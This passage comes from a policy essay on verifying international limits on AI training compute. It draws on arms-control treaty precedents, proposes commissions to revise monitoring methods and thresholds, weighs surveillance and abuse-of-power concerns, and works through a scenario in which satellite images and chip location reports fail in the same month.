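
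For now, inspection deadlines look like the better default. Governments could test licences on a few large clusters, with a slowdown instead of a full stop, and use them more widely only if hostile testers failed to break them.

### Promises not to obstruct

Cold War treaties tried to prevent the loss of monitoring by forbidding some of its causes. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a side that already assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so.

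Later treaties went further. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but never brought into force, banned encrypting missile-test signals when this would impede verification. The INF Treaty let each side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of certain missile shelters within six hours so that satellites could see inside.

An equivalent for compute could cover the following methods:

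| Method | What each side would promise | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Not to jam them, or order companies to withhold images of declared sites | Delay images of a war zone by a few days |
| Heat and power readings | Not to hide equipment in order to defeat them | Keep using existing indoor designs |
| Chip reports | Not to block, delay or forge them | Take chips offline for repairs, with notice |
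| Network taps | Not to encrypt traffic in a way that prevents the agreed checks | Encrypt it against everyone else |
| Production and trade records | Not to destroy or reclassify them to hide chips | Keep prices and customers' names confidential |
| Staff | Not to punish people for reporting violations to the verifier | Punish leaks of unrelated secrets |

The promise about satellite companies would be an important addition. The older clauses protected a state's own satellites, but the restrictions of 2026 came largely from these companies and the governments that regulate them. The exemption for existing designs would be a weakness, because some ordinary data centres already have no visible cooling equipment.

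No government would promise to let a rival hack its data centres. The ABM Treaty protected only methods that a state used in line with generally recognised principles of international law, which left room to argue about whether spying was protected. An AI agreement could avoid some of that argument by listing the protected methods.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit research that endangers the agreement's verifiability, as well as concealment. The research ban could be very broad, since ordinary progress in chips or distributed training also makes violations easier to hide. A narrower rule might require a government to give notice before deploying a technology that defeats a listed verification method, and to help replace that method.

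### Changing methods and thresholds

Someone has to judge whether an obstruction was deliberate and decide what should replace a failed method. Under the ABM Treaty, the Standing Consultative Commission did this. American and Soviet officials met there privately at least twice a year, and could discuss accidental interference with satellites and propose amendments to the treaty.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained through the commission about shelters the United States had put over missile silos during construction. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The commission achieved much less when the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty. American satellites found it in 1983, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. Commissions seem better at clearing up misunderstandings than at getting a government to admit a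 violation.

New START's commission could change technical details without a formal amendment, as long as the changes didn't affect either side's substantive rights or duties. An AI commission with the same power could replace a broken sensor with an equivalent one. *Chip Use Verification*, a draft treaty article from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make the treaty's own agency lead research into better methods. A separate body should probably approve new methods, since an agency that invents a more revealing one has an interest in using it.

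Compute thresholds need to change more often than most arms-control limits. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed limit is 1.7 times too high after six months. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend that an expert panel review the limit regularly and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They point to the EU, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without full parliamentary approval.

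**Preventing escape.** Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could escape a limit by blocking every reduction. Negotiators could instead let a reduction stand until both governments cancelled it. They could also cap automatic reductions at threefold a year, so that experts or a rival couldn't use the procedure to shut down an industry. But the limit would then fall behind if efficiency improved more than threefold a year.

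Aarne and Petrie describe a more covert way for a government to evade rules that chips enforce. It could publicly approve a stricter rule but secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of its chips. They suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that won't sign two rules for the same period. They also discuss a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. This would protect users from abusive new rules, but it wouldn't suit a training limit that has to fall as efficiency improves.

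**Preventing spying.** Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both, so states keep arming even when an agreement would save them money. Harack regards this trade-off as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

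Suppose a verifier needs at least 12 inspections a year, and the host believes that more than 20 would expose military secrets. Both would accept any number from 12 to 20. If hiding chips becomes easier and the verifier now needs 25, no number will satisfy both sides, and the agreement may collapse even though nobody has cheated. Under any revision procedure, the parties should therefore consider how much each new method reveals as well as how much it detects.

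Some methods reveal very little. A test that releases only a pass or a fail reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 tests reveal at most 125 bytes. Governments could also publish the designs of the equipment and keep secret only which sites or records the verifier will check next. Harack recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce what an inspector could learn by accident.

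### Surveillance, abuse of power and false confidence

Some critics think strict control of compute could do as much harm as the AI systems it would restrain. Whoever ran the regime would control a resource that much of the economy needs. A government that was becoming authoritarian could use that control to stay in power permanently, and critics point out that democracy is already weakening in many countries.

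These critics also reject the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching the people who use the electricity, but an AI chip is a general-purpose tool. Finding forbidden work requires checking how people use the chips, and the critics say no known technique can pick out only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy.

Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the United States already regulates addictive medicines much as Plan A would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. He admits that the rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, while a chip expert he consulted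 guessed that it would start from the 20th.

Plan A would also leave existing phones and laptops alone. According to Alexander, it estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, governments might have to put the devices under a cap-and-trade system or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

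The comparison with medicines is good evidence that governments can track a product without watching the whole population. It is much weaker evidence about off-switches, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a real loss of freedom. A government could adopt that ban and omit the parts of the plan meant to spread power, such as the duty to publish research. But Alexander argues that an unregulated race could also give great power to one company or government.

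Aarne and Petrie separate verification from enforcement. If chips only report, each owner knows what it is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. Governments gain much more power if they can also stop the chips. This is a good reason to begin with reporting, though an owner that expects punishment for refusing isn't fully free to refuse. Staff need protection too. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors would strengthen interviews with staff, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

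A regime with many methods could also create false confidence, because more sensors won't help if nobody acts on their alarms. After every alarm, a person has to decide whether a gap is an accounting error or a secret project, and officials who have staked their careers on the agreement may prefer the innocent explanation.

Verifiers can test part of the regime by planting violations. Suppose they hide 20 small groups of chips and inspectors find 12. The measured detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81 per cent. A hostile government would probably hide its chips better, so the detection rate against one could be lower. Aarne and Petrie similarly want intelligence agencies and other testers to attack the production of monitoring hardware and be rewarded if they succeed. Sensors can't measure whether officials will report a finding that embarrasses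 their own government, so such tests should check that too.

### Images and chip reports fail in the same month

Suppose two governments have agreed to ban training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. One has a declared data centre with 100,000 H100e, and the verifier can't rule out another 50,000 elsewhere. The verifier uses commercial satellite images, signed location reports from the chips, network taps with separate keys, inspections and interviews.

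On day 1 a war begins nearby, and satellite companies stop selling images of the region. On day 10 the chip maker discovers that somebody has copied its signing keys. It cancels them, and the location reports stop.

The missing images are the less urgent problem, because a short gap is unlikely to hide the construction of a large site. The companies would have to release images of declared sites after a few days under the promise not to obstruct.

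The chip reports matter more. The verifier doesn't know when the thief first used the keys, so it has to distrust earlier reports too. There could be up to 50,000 hidden chips, which would need at least 58 days for the forbidden run. Adding 50,000 chips from the declared site could cut this to 29 days, so the verifier needs to find out quickly whether any chips have left the site.

The default rule gives inspectors access within three days. On day 13 they switch on 230 randomly chosen chips, which gives them a 90 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 are missing or fake. They can't rely on the chips' signatures, so they test how the hardware performs. The taps still show what the data centre is doing. The forbidden run would take about 69 million of the site's 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. Inspectors can therefore rule out a full run there if they can use the taps to account for a little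 over 4 per cent of the site's capacity.

Licences that lapse unless renewed could make this month worse if renewals depended on the cancelled keys. Honest owners' chips would stop within a week, while the thief might be able to forge renewals. The licences would need different keys from the location reports, and a spare set in case the licence keys leaked.

If the inspectors find nothing wrong, the data centre keeps working while the maker issues new keys, and the verifier adds about 1,000 chips to its margin of error. If the government turns the inspectors away on day 13, the refusal counts as a violation of the agreement and the permitted compute begins to fall. The verifier can use the taps to check whether the owner obeys. If the government cuts those off too on day 14, it could finish the run by about day 33 using its declared and hidden chips together. The other government would have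 less than three weeks to respond, and stopping shipments of new chips wouldn't interrupt a run on chips already installed.
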